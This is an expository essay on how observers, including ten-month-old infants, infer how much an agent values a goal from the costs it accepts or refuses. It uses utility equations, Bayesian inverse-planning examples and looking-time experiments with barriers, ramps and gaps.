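# Inferring how much an agent values a goal from the costs it pays

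## What a cost paid reveals about a goal

People judge how much someone wants a thing partly by what that person gives up to get it. Suppose a woman crosses a room to take a banana from a bowl, but on another day, when the bowl is empty, she goes without rather than walk to the shop. An observer who sees both days can tell roughly how much she wants a banana without asking her. She wants one enough to cross a room but not enough to walk to the shop. Developmental psychologists study how early in life people begin to reason this way. Economists use the same reasoning to put a money value on things nobody sells, such as a public park. Other researchers have tried it on animals, which cannot answer questions, and on AI language models, whose answers are hard to trust.

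*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a person reaching for an apple. The person may be hungry, may be fetching the apple for someone else, or may prefer a banana but not enough to go and buy one. The movement is the same in each case, but the cases differ in how much the person values each fruit and what it would take to get it.

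### Reward, cost and utility

The *reward* of an outcome is how much it is worth to the agent, before anything comes off for the trouble of getting it. (An agent here is anyone or anything that chooses between actions.) The *cost* is whatever the agent gives up or suffers on the way: effort, time, money, risk, or some other option that she lets go. *Utility* is what remains after the subtraction:

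U = R − C

In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, named for their theory, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) proposed that people use this equation to understand one another from early in life. In their version, the agent estimates the utility of each plan and takes the best one, or does nothing if every plan's utility is below zero. Liu and colleagues give an example with two goals. One is worth 1 to the agent and costs 2 to reach, so its utility is −1. The other is worth 5 and costs 3, so its utility is 2. The agent chooses the second goal even though it costs more, which an observer who expected her only to save effort would not have predicted.

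The theory describes how people *think* others decide. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues state that it does not describe how people really decide, and they note that utility theory fails to predict behavior in many economic settings. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but accurate enough for everyday use. An observer can therefore apply the calculus correctly and still be wrong about the person. Anyone who wants to infer how much a person values a goal from the costs they pay needs separate evidence that the person behaves roughly as the equation requires.

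### Bounds from accepted and refused costs

An observer cannot see the reward R, but can often see whether the agent acts when the cost is C. If she acts, the utility was above zero, so R was greater than C and the cost is a lower bound on R. If she declines, R was less than C, so the cost is an upper bound.

Suppose the walk across the room takes 3 units of effort and the trip to the shop takes 5. The woman made the walk but refused the trip, so a banana is worth between 3 and 5 to her. To narrow that range, the observer needs to see her respond to an option in between. Suppose a neighbor has bananas, and going next door takes 4 units of effort. If she goes, a banana is worth between 4 and 5 to her, and if she stays home, it is worth between 3 and 4.

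How much an observer learns from an agent's choice depends on the size of the cost. Suppose the observer knows at the start only that the reward is between 0 and 10. If the agent pays a cost of 9, the reward must be between 9 and 10, but if she pays a cost of 1, the observer can rule out only rewards below 1. The pattern reverses for refusals, since turning down a cost of 1 shows that the reward is tiny, while turning down a cost of 9 shows very little. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues derive this pattern from the theory, and it matches ordinary judgment. If a friend would not cross the street for a birthday party, we conclude that the party matters little to them, but we conclude almost nothing if they did not cross an ocean for it.

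An observer who knows the reward can use the same reasoning to infer the cost. Someone who acts for a small reward probably finds the action easy, and someone who passes up a large reward probably finds it hard.

An upper bound inferred from a refusal can be too low if the observer overlooks something the agent would have had to give up. Suppose that on the day of the empty bowl the woman had a friend visiting, and the friend's company was worth 4 to her. She would have left for the shop only if the banana was worth more than 9, the trip and the lost company together. Her staying home then shows that the banana was worth less than 9, but an observer who counted only the walk would wrongly put it below 5. The same kind of oversight doesn't make a lower bound false. If she gave up something else as well when she crossed the room, the banana must have been worth even more than 3, so "at least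 3" is still true.

### Which one, and by how much

Often the choice is between two things rather than between one thing and nothing. If someone takes an orange over an apple, then R(orange) − C(orange) is greater than R(apple) − C(apple), and rearranging gives:

R(orange) − R(apple) > C(orange) − C(apple)

In words, the gap in reward is bigger than the gap in cost. When both fruits lie within easy reach, the gap in cost is zero, so the observer learns only that the orange is worth more, not how much more.

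Jara-Ettinger and colleagues then move the orange to the top shelf. If reaching it takes 4 extra units of climbing and the person climbs, they value the orange more than the apple by over 4 units. If they take the apple from the low shelf, we can infer only that they don't value the orange more by over 4 units. We can't tell which fruit they like more, because they might prefer the apple, have no preference, or prefer the orange by only 2 or 3 units, too little to make the climb worthwhile. Liu (2021), in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, makes the same point about an apple close at hand and a banana across the room.

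Philosophers and economists call information about preferences *ordinal* if it gives only the order of the options, and *cardinal* if it also gives the size of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out an ordinal representation in which an agent prefers A to B if and only if A gets the larger number. The numbers 2 and 1 represent that preference as well as 1,000 and 1 do, so the size of the gap means nothing. On a cardinal scale, gaps can be compared, as they can with temperature, where 43°C is as far above 41°C as 29°C is above 27°C.

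Deriving a cardinal scale from choices requires something more than the choices themselves. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles. If a person is indifferent between a sure apple and a gamble with an 80% chance of an orange and a 20% chance of nothing, then the apple's value is four fifths of the way from the value of nothing to the value of the orange. Costs can be used in a similar way, with effort or money as the measure instead of probability.

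An observer can infer a goal's value only as precisely as the costs are measured. Suppose the observer knows that three hills are low, medium and high, but not how much harder each is to climb than the last. An agent climbs the low hill for one goal but refuses the medium one. For a second goal, it climbs the medium hill but refuses the high one. The second goal must be worth more to the agent, even if it reached both goals equally often. The difference in value could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the whole difference in cost between the low and high hills. Liu and colleagues used this pattern in their infant experiments, and they attribute to the infants only an ordinal understanding of reward.

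Even an exact physical measurement of a cost may reveal less than it seems to about how much an agent values a goal. As Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note, the first steps of a long walk cost less than the last ones, so someone who will walk two kilometers for one thing and only one kilometer for another does not necessarily value the first twice as much.

### One climb, several explanations

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the action costs. Usually the observer has to guess the cost as well as the value of the goal, and this is the central difficulty with the inference.

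A man climbs a steep hill to a café. He may badly want what the café serves, or he may be so fit that the climb takes him little effort. He may also have thought from the bottom that the slope was gentle, or he may just like climbing. The climb shows only that the reward minus the cost, R − C, looked positive to him. A reward of 9 with a cost of 8 produces the same climb as a reward of 2 with a cost of 1. If he goes again next week, the mistaken belief becomes unlikely, since he now knows the hill. But repeating the climb will not separate the other explanations. The observer needs different evidence, such as how easily he climbs other hills, or whether he climbs this one when the café is closed.

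The psychologist Fritz Heider drew a related distinction in 1958. *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation* (Weiner and Kukla, 1970) summarizes it as "can" and "try", meaning that reaching a goal takes both ability and motivation. Weiner and Kukla asked 20 male university students to play schoolteachers and give imaginary pupils gold stars as rewards or red stars as punishments, based on each pupil's ability, effort and exam result. For the same result, the students graded pupils more favorably if they had tried, and also if they had low ability. This is only indirect evidence about the inference from cost, because the students were grading pupils rather than estimating their desires. But it does suggest that people give more credit for an achievement that must have been harder. The effect of ability was less reliable than the effect of effort, and it disappeared when 18 high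 school students did the same task.

Observers can still make inferences, partly because costs and rewards are not wholly private. Some people find walking harder than others do, but a long walk is harder for everybody than a short one, and two cookies are better than one. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that observers can account for this common part first and attribute the rest to the individual. They also suppose that observers assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and wait until this default fails to explain what they see before considering that someone might enjoy the action itself. That seems a sensible place to start, but it describes how observers reason and is not evidence about the man on the hill.

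### What the inference assumes

Reading a paid cost as a measure of desire takes at least these assumptions about the agent:

- **The agent knows the cost.** People act on the costs they expect. If the man thought the hill would cost him 2 and it really cost 8, his setting out shows that the café was worth more than 2, and an observer who uses the true figure will overrate his desire. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes preferences as "belief-dependent dispositions", and on that view a choice never reveals a preference except together with what the chooser believed.
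- **The agent dislikes the cost.** A hill that someone would happily climb for its own sake puts no lower bound on the value of the café, and effort sometimes adds to the value of what it achieves.
- **The agent weighs the cost against the reward.** Someone who walks up every morning out of habit may not be comparing anything. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues limit their theory to intentional behavior for this reason, leaving out habits, reflexes and accidents. Even careful choosers waver when two options are close in utility, which blurs the bounds, so working models replace them with probabilities.
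- **The agent is not performing for an audience.** A textbook from Lumen Learning has the example of a diner who leaves a big tip. He may be generous, or he may want to impress his friends. The money is just as real in both cases, but in the second it buys a reputation, and costs that people stage for onlookers are a poor guide to the desire on display.

When these assumptions fail, an observer can overestimate or underestimate how much someone values a goal. An observer who overlooks the climber's fitness, his enjoyment or his audience will think he wants the café more than he does. Hidden costs cause the opposite error. If a neighbor with a bad knee declines to help carry a sofa, an observer unaware of the knee will underestimate how much the neighbor cares. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suspect that people often make this mistake about others who fail to help them, because they assume everyone's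 costs are like their own.

### Where the idea comes from

In psychology, the idea goes back mainly to Heider's 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. Reisenzein and Rudolph explain in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* that, for Heider, perceiving a person means reconstructing their beliefs and desires from their behavior, using a great deal of background knowledge about how people work. In *Fritz Heider*, Malle and Ickes (2000) trace this view to his doctoral thesis on how the senses recover objects from light and sound, a process he named attribution. Harold Kelley later added the augmentation effect, in which observers judge whatever drove an action to be stronger when the person acted despite a cost. Klein (2011) proposed that people make a similar inference about methods, judging a method to be especially effective for the goal at hand when it harms their other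 goals.

The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early 1900s that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order of people's preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach, X is at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X when Y is also available. A standard objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that many choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student's choice of degree, for instance, depends partly on what the student believes it will lead to.

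## How an observer works back from cost to value

The bounds in the previous section assume the agent never makes mistakes. Suppose a woman crosses the room for a banana on Monday but stays on the sofa on Tuesday, with nothing else changed. If the walk costs 3, the banana would have to be worth both more and less than 3. People are often inconsistent like this, so an observer can treat each choice as evidence that makes some rewards more probable and others less, without ruling any out.

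Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out a method for inferring goals from actions and compared it to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, while a viewer has to recover the scene from the image. Similarly, a planner works out what to do from its goals, and an observer has to recover the goals from the actions. Recovering the goals is harder than planning because many combinations of reward and cost lead to the same action, so the observer needs some idea beforehand of which combinations are likely.

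### A planner that makes mistakes

Inverse planning begins with a *forward model*, a rule that predicts what an agent would probably do given its rewards and costs. In the usual rule, the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility. The number β, or choice consistency, measures how reliably the agent picks the better option.

Take an agent who can either accept a cost C to get a reward R or do nothing. Accepting has a utility of R − C and doing nothing has a utility of 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the chance of accepting is exp(β(R − C)) divided by exp(β(R − C)) + 1, which simplifies to the logistic rule:

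P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R − C)))

When the reward R equals the cost C, the agent accepts half the time, whatever β is. With β = 1, it accepts 73% of the time if the reward exceeds the cost by one unit, 95% of the time if the reward exceeds it by three, and 27% of the time if the reward falls one unit short. At β = 0, the agent accepts half the time regardless of the reward and cost. As β grows, the rule approaches the strict one, in which the agent accepts whenever R is above C.

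Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the same rule but write the noise parameter as κ = 1/β. They attribute the noise to agents' inexact estimates of their own utilities.

The zero in the rule stands for the value of doing nothing, but sometimes the agent's alternative is worth more than that. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. If the office coffee is worth 2 to her, going to the café makes sense only if its value to her exceeds the cost of the walk by at least 2.

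### Running the model backward

The observer also needs a *prior*, meaning the probability of each combination of reward and cost before seeing the agent do anything. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the forward model:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) P(R, C)

Here A is the set of actions the observer saw, and P(A | R, C), which comes from the forward model, is the probability that an agent with rewards R and costs C would have acted that way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms for every combination of R and C, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

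Suppose an agent faces low, medium and high barriers, which cost 1, 3 and 5 to jump. For target A, it jumps the low barrier but refuses the medium one. For target B, it jumps the medium barrier but refuses the high one. Liu and colleagues showed infants this pattern, but here the observer knows the exact costs. She assumes β = 1 and, before seeing any jumps, considers each target equally likely to be worth 0, 2, 4 or 6.

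If target A is worth 2, the agent accepts the cost of 1 with probability 0.731. It refuses the cost of 3 with the same probability, because the target's value is one unit above the first cost and one unit below the second. The product of the two probabilities is 0.534. If target A is worth 6, the agent accepts the first cost with probability 0.993 but refuses the second with probability only 0.047, so the product is 0.047. The "fit" columns below hold these products, and the "after" columns hold the posterior.

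| Possible reward | Before | Target A: fit | Target A: after | Target B: fit | Target B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.534 | 0.489 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.534 | 0.489 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| Mean reward | 3.0 | | 2.2 | | 3.8 |

The agent reached each target once and refused each target once, so the costs distinguish the targets but a count of its choices would not. Even with the costs, the observer still gives a probability of nearly one in four that target A is worth nothing to the agent, whereas under the strict rule target A would have to be worth between 1 and 3.

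If the two targets are now offered side by side at equal cost, the costs cancel, and the chance of choosing B for any pair of rewards is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_B − R_A))). The observer doesn't know which pair is the true one, so she computes this chance for all sixteen pairs and averages the results, weighting each by its pair's probability. The average is 0.72. Baker and colleagues predict an agent's future actions by the same kind of averaging.

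Putting the two mean rewards straight into the formula gives 0.84, which is too high because it leaves out a 25% chance that the targets are worth the same and a 12% chance that target A is worth more.

### Changing the evidence

The table below repeats the calculation with one thing changed at a time.

| Version | Mean reward, target A | Mean reward, target B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
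| Original | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.72 |
| More consistent agent (β = 3) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| Less consistent agent (β = 0.5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.58 |
| No refusals seen | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.60 |
| All costs may be half as large | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.69 |
| Costs for target B may be 2 lower | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.61 |

Lowering the consistency parameter β weakens the prediction in two ways. Past choices provide less information about the rewards, so both posterior means move closer to the prior mean of 3, and the next choice is noisier. At β = 0, the observer learns nothing from the choices, and the agent chooses B with probability one half. The observer can't determine β from the choices alone, because halving β while doubling every reward and cost leaves all the probabilities the same.

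An agent may also look inconsistent because the observer has missed something. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. An observer who assumes she has one fixed destination has to treat the reversal as noise, while one who allows for other explanations can suppose that she changed her mind or dropped off a letter. When they fitted models to viewers' judgments of moving dots, the model with a single fixed goal fitted best with more noise (β = 0.5) than the model that let goals change (β = 2).

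The rule handles random errors better than systematic ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which describes a system that infers goals from written descriptions, notes that the rule can account for non-systematic departures from the best action but not for other kinds of imperfect rationality. For example, someone who always expects a barrier to cost 2 less than it does will jump the medium barrier for a target worth only 2, and the observer will rate the target at about 4. Because her error is consistent, watching her for longer makes the observer more confident in the wrong value.

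One fix is to include the agent's beliefs in the model. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the agent plans from the world as it believes it to be, and the observer infers its goal and beliefs together. This avoids the false assumption that the agent's beliefs are always correct, but the observer must infer more unknowns from the same actions.

Without the refusals, the observer has only lower bounds on what each target is worth to the agent. She still estimates a higher value for target B than for target A, but both estimates rise and the gap between them halves. Having seen only that the agent would accept a cost of 1 for target A, she gives a 34% probability that it is worth 6, compared with 4% when she had also seen the refusal.

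Without the refusal, the estimates also depend heavily on the highest reward the prior allows. If the observer had thought rewards of 8 and 10 just as likely as the others, her estimate for target A would rise from 3.8 to 5.9 without the refusal, but would stay at 2.2 with it. So if an observer has seen someone accept costs but never refuse them, much of any precise estimate she gives comes from her prior.

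**Uncertain costs.** The last two rows of the table cover two kinds of doubt about the barriers. In the first, the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is unusually strong, which would halve the cost of every jump. The estimated values of both targets fall, but the comparison between them is almost as reliable because an error about the agent's strength would shift both estimates in the same direction.

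In the second case, the observer suspects that a hidden step on the way to target B lowers the cost of each jump there by 2 units. She gives this even odds too. If the step exists, the agent actually accepted a cost of 1 and refused a cost of 3, exactly as it did for target A, so the evidence about the two targets' values is the same. The estimate for target B drops to 3.0, and the chance of choosing it drops to 0.61. After seeing the agent's choices, she still gives the step even odds, because a less valuable target with a step explains them exactly as well as a more valuable target without one. She would have to look for the step to find out whether it exists.

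### The claim that people reason this way

The naive utility calculus is the claim that people actually follow something like the procedure described so far.

Baker and colleagues tested part of this claim by showing 16 adults short animations of dots moving through mazes. They told the viewers that each dot was an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall across the middle had a gap. When a dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, viewers rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, even when the dot's last few steps fit both goals equally well. The path through the gap was the shorter way to the lower goal, so the detour was evidence against that goal.

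The inverse planning model that let goals change correlated with the viewers' average ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move scored 0.96. The model and the rule make much the same predictions in most of the mazes, so the better evidence for the model comes from the mazes with the gap, where the crude rule predicts about equal ratings for the two goals but the viewers rated them differently. The correlations also use ratings averaged over all the viewers, so they don't show that any one person's judgments followed the model so closely.

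These mazes test only which goal people infer, not how much they think the agent wants it. In Baker and colleagues' model, each step has a cost until the dot reaches its goal, and all goals are worth the same. The naive utility calculus adds rewards that vary in size, and the observer infers costs and rewards together. In one example from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and can collect one of two packages on the way, or neither. From the agent's path, their model estimates that the blue terrain is easier to cross than the pink and that the white package is worth more than the orange one. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that, in scenarios with several sources of cost and reward, the full calculus fitted people's judgments better than simple goal-inference models did.

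People's prior beliefs seem to affect their inferences roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *What people learn from punishment*, participants saw how an authority responded to an act, then judged how wrong the act was and what the authority's motives were. An inverse planning model captured how these judgments varied with what participants believed beforehand and how sure they were. The researchers repeatedly fitted the model to five scenarios and used it to predict the sixth, which guards against tuning it to the answers. Punishment is very different from jumping barriers, though, so the study supports the general method more than any particular account of effort.

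All of this evidence concerns observers, not the agents they watch. The dots in Baker and colleagues' study had no goals, yet viewers' judgments about what the dots' goals were followed an orderly and predictable pattern.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think the common-sense theory is basically right. They argue that we understand one another more often than not, and suggest that the first economists to write down utility theory may have been formalizing common sense. Their view seems plausible for reaching and walking, where mistakes soon become obvious. But their argument rests on everyday success, and an observer can't use it to judge how wrong she is about a particular agent.

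### Splitting an action into cost and reward

In the worked example, the observer used the previous section's default assumption that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding. The equation doesn't require this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that an agent may instead find the action rewarding and the outcome costly, or find both rewarding. In Bayesian terms, the default is a prior that gives most of its weight to one way of assigning cost and reward to an action and its outcome.

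For the man who climbs a hill to a café, the café might be worth 4 and the climb might cost 3. Or the café might be worth nothing to him and the climb might be a pleasure worth 1. His utility is 1 in both cases, so with β = 1 he sets out with a probability of 0.731 in both. The climb therefore doesn't help the observer choose between the two explanations. If her default assumption led her to favor the first by 9 to 1 before he climbed, she should still favor it by 9 to 1 afterward.

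Then she sees him climb on a day when he knows the café is closed. The chance of this is 0.047 if he dislikes climbing and 0.731 if he enjoys it, about fifteen times higher. This raises her probability that he enjoys climbing from 10% to 63%. An observer who started with odds of 99 to 1 that he dislikes climbing would reach only 13% after the same climb, and would need to see a second such climb before thinking it more likely than not that he enjoys it.

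## What infants infer from physical effort

Unlike adults, infants can't say which goal they think a moving figure is after, so developmental psychologists measure how long they look at an event. Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect, so a researcher can show them two possible outcomes, time their looking, and work out which outcome they expected.

### The looking-time method

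*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) describes a typical session. A baby sits on a parent's lap in front of a large screen, and the parent keeps their eyes closed to avoid influencing the baby. In each trial, an animation repeats until the baby has looked at it for 60 seconds in total or has looked away for two seconds in a row. The researcher runs trials until the baby loses interest, which means looking less than half as long during the last three trials as during the first three. This stage is called *habituation*. The researcher then alternates between two test events and times how long the baby looks at each. The person doing the timing can see the baby's face but not the animation, so they cannot favor either event.

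Babies also look longer at events for reasons other than surprise, such as speed or novelty. *How we know what babies know* explains that looking can reveal what infants can perceive, what they learn during the trials, or what they knew beforehand. Researchers therefore need control groups who see the same movements in a setting where neither event should be surprising. Researchers also can't always predict which way a difference will go. Before their first experiment on cost and value, Liu and colleagues did not know whether infants would spend more or less time looking at an unexpected choice, so they planned a statistical test that allowed for either result.

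### Efficient actions and preferred objects

In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animated figure that jumped over an obstacle to reach a goal. They then removed the obstacle and showed the figure making the same jump in one test event and going straight to the goal in the other. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. They seemed to expect the figure to take the easier route once it could.

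There are simpler explanations, however. Infants might know only that agents move in straight lines when nothing is in the way, or they might learn during the session that this particular figure jumps just high enough to clear whatever is in front of it.

Liu and Spelke tested these explanations with 60 six-month-olds in three groups of 20. The first group watched a figure jump barriers 3, 5 and 6 units tall, adjusting its jump to each one. Then a barrier only 1 unit tall appeared, and the figure cleared it with either a low jump or a needlessly high one. Both paths were curved, so an expectation of straight paths could not explain a difference in looking time. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.24 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.35 seconds.

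The second group saw the same movements with the barriers behind the goal, where they blocked nothing. These infants looked at the two jumps for about the same time, so the high jump was not more interesting in itself. The third group first saw the figure jump for no reason, then saw a low barrier block its way for the first time. They also looked longer at the high jump (12.54 seconds versus 10.20), although nothing in the session could have taught them that this figure saved effort.

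Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (*Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, 2021) repeated the first of these experiments over video calls with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months. The infants again looked longer at the high jump (19.68 seconds against 14.08). In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent took the harder of two ways to the same goal.

Even infants too young to reach for things seem to expect others to reach efficiently under some conditions. In experiments from Liu's dissertation, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up. With the barrier gone, they looked longer at the same curved reach than at a direct one. They showed no such difference when the hand stopped short of the object and the light came on half a second later. So infants can expect others to perform an action efficiently without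 having performed it themselves, though it helps if they can see what the action achieves.

Other research examines which object an agent wants. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old place than when it reached for the same toy in its new place. They apparently took the toy, not the place, to be the goal. Woo (2023) found in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that three-month-olds could learn either kind of goal, depending on whether the person kept reaching for the same object or to the same place.

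Infants usually infer that an agent prefers an object only after seeing the agent choose it over another. According to *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants who watch a hand grasp the only object present typically do not look longer when the hand later grasps a different object instead.

An infant could pass all of these tests without using an agent's effort to judge how much it wants something. Gergely's infants saw one goal and two routes to it that took different amounts of effort, while Woodward's infants saw two goals that were equally easy to reach.

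### Barriers, ramps and gaps

Liu and colleagues varied the costs and the goals together. They showed 80 ten-month-olds animations in which a round figure, the agent, responded to two others, target A and target B, named as in the previous section's worked example. In the first experiment, a target jumped and made a noise, the agent turned and started toward it, and a barrier fell between them. The agent looked up at the barrier, then either made a pleased "Mmmm!" and jumped over it, or made a doubtful "Hmmm..." and went back to where it had started.

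As in the worked example, the agent jumped the low barrier but not the medium one for target A, and the medium barrier but not the high one for target B. Infants saw these four events in a loop over six trials. In the test, the agent stood midway between the two targets on flat ground with no barriers, and went to target A in some trials and target B in others. An infant who inferred that the agent valued B more should be surprised to see it choose A.

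The second experiment used ramps of three steepnesses instead of barriers, and the third used gaps of three widths in the ground. In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the agent chose target A.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking when agent chose A | Looking when agent chose B | Effect size (standard deviations) | p-value (two-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.41 s | 21.79 s | 0.50 | 0.019 |
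| Ramps | 24 | 30.94 s | 27.05 s | 0.41 | 0.031 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.05 s | 17.47 s | 0.40 | 0.036 |
| All three | 80 | 26.99 s | 21.64 s | 0.42 | below 0.001 |

Liu and colleagues fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance for every experiment, and they also publicly registered the plan for the gap experiment. After the barrier experiment showed which direction to expect, they switched to one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The ramp and gap results don't depend on this choice, since their p-values are also below the usual threshold of 0.05 on the two-tailed tests in the table.

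Each experiment alone is modest evidence, though. The samples were small, all three p-values are fairly close to the significance threshold, and the differences between infants were much larger than the average difference between the two events.

The ramp result looks the least secure. *What's worth the effort*, an earlier conference paper (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), reported a smaller effect for the ramps, of 0.35 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. The order of the test events also mattered. Infants who saw the agent choose target A first looked longer at that choice (28.70 seconds) than at the choice of B (20.01 seconds), while infants who saw the agent choose B first looked at the two almost equally long (34.56 seconds for A and 34.65 for B).

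The second group may have made the same inference even though its average looking times don't show it. Infants may look longer at whichever event comes first because it is new. This novelty effect would add to any surprise at the choice of A in the first group and cancel it in the second. The averages are what we would see if surprise and novelty each added a little over 4 seconds of looking. Since half the infants saw each order, the novelty effect drops out of the overall comparison. This explanation fits the averages well, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the infants in the barrier experiment showed no clear effect of order.

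The replication by Chuey and colleagues tested only whether infants expect agents to act efficiently, so it does not directly test whether they infer value from cost. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant, because 13-month-olds in that study responded in the same way when the cost was danger instead of effort. But several of the same researchers ran that study, so it is not an independent check.

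### Could the infants have used a simpler cue?

Infants might have formed the same expectation from some visible feature of the agent's movements, without any notion of cost. Liu and colleagues designed the animations to make this harder. The agent approached each target equally often and refused each equally often, with the same sounds, so infants could not have inferred its preference from the number of approaches or its apparent mood. All the jumps in a given experiment took the same time, so infants could not have inferred the preference from how long the agent took to reach each target.

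Other features did vary with cost, but not the same ones in each experiment:

- **Barriers.** The agent covered the same horizontal distance in every jump, but for higher barriers it had to travel along a longer path, faster and higher.
- **Ramps.** All the slopes were 10 units long, at angles of about 12, 39 and 64 degrees. Path length and speed were therefore equal, but the agent ended up higher on a steeper ramp.
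- **Gaps.** Every jump reached the same height, but a wider gap took a longer and faster jump.

An infant who judged only by path length or speed would have failed with the ramps, and one who judged only by height would have failed with the gaps. But the costlier actions should all take more effort.

In these experiments, the harder action also took the agent past a bigger obstacle, whether taller, steeper or wider. Infants may simply expect agents to like whatever lies beyond the bigger obstacle. The work on danger provides weak evidence against this, because ten-month-olds did not respond consistently to trenches that differed in depth. If infants went by size alone, they should have responded to a deeper trench as well as to a wider one. The evidence is weak because infants can fail a task for many reasons.

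The gap experiment also mixes effort with risk. Infants first watched a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter. Liu, Pepe and colleagues later asked 19 adults about jumps like these, and the adults thought that wider gaps would take more effort and that the agent would be less likely to make it across. The infants may have thought of the wide gap as tiring, risky, or both. This makes little difference to the inference from cost to value, since risk is a cost too, but it makes the gaps a less pure test of effort than the ramps.

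Liu and colleagues also wrote a computer model of the inference, based on the inverse planning described in the previous section. They tested it and simpler versions against their three experiments and the earlier findings on efficiency and preference. As Liu describes in her dissertation, one simpler version measured cost by path length alone, so that moving five meters counted the same in any direction. It therefore gave all the ramps the same cost, because they were equally long. Another version measured value by how often the agent chose a goal, which failed because the agent approached both targets equally often. Others handled costs and rewards separately, without combining them in a single utility. Only the full model accounted for all the findings.

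This is good evidence that no one of those cues is the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that infants have several rules and apply whichever one fits the scene, because someone could choose a set of rules to match a handful of known results. The full model has the advantage of explaining all the results with one principle, and it would gain more support if it correctly predicted infants' reactions to a new kind of cost.

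Even if infants have a single idea of cost, we don't know what it consists of. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants might draw on their own experience of exertion, an intuitive grasp of physical force, or both. Ten-month-olds can't yet jump or climb ramps, but they have exerted themselves by lifting their arms and struggling to keep their balance.

### An ordering of the two targets

The infants' reactions show which target they expected the agent to choose, but not how much more they thought it valued that target. Both targets were equally easy to reach in the test, so the choice depended only on which one the agent preferred. The difference in looking time was larger for barriers (6.6 seconds) than for ramps (3.9 seconds), but this doesn't mean that infants inferred a stronger preference in the barrier experiment. Nobody knows how to convert seconds of looking into units of value, and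 infants may look longer because one animation is livelier than another. To test whether infants infer the strength of a preference, researchers could make the preferred target (B) harder to reach than the other (A), and see whether infants expect the agent to switch to A once the extra effort is large enough.

Infants may also have worked out the order without comparing different amounts of effort. They may have attended only to the two events with the medium barrier, where the agent jumped for target B but refused to jump for target A. Because the barrier was the same both times, they could have inferred that the agent prefers B without using effort to infer value, much as Woodward's infants inferred a preference from a choice between options that took equal effort.

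This alternative is hard to dismiss because all the evidence that B is worth more comes from the medium events. With the earlier example's costs of 1, 3 and 5, those events show that A is worth less than 3 and B is worth more than 3, so B is worth more than A. The other two events show only that A is worth more than 1 and B is worth less than 5, which if anything suggests that A is worth more.

The same is true if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. In the earlier example, an observer who used all four events gave a 72% chance that the agent would choose B. She would have given 86% if she had used only the two medium events.

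If the infants had given all four events equal weight, counting each approach as a sign of liking and each refusal as a sign of dislike, the two targets would have tied. So if they relied on approaches and refusals, they must have given more weight to the medium events. They may have understood that an agent reveals little by clearing a tiny barrier or turning back from a huge one. A much less interesting possibility is that the two medium events came one right after the other in the repeating loop, as the conference paper describes it, which would have made them easy to compare.

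Liu, Pepe and colleagues raise this alternative in their study of danger, which used the same design, and report evidence against it in their supplementary analyses. They also analyzed infants' attention to each of the four events. Their infants were older and watched jumps over trenches of different depths, so the data are only indirect evidence about the ten-month-olds. Measures of attention can show that infants watched all four events, but not which ones they relied on when forming an expectation.

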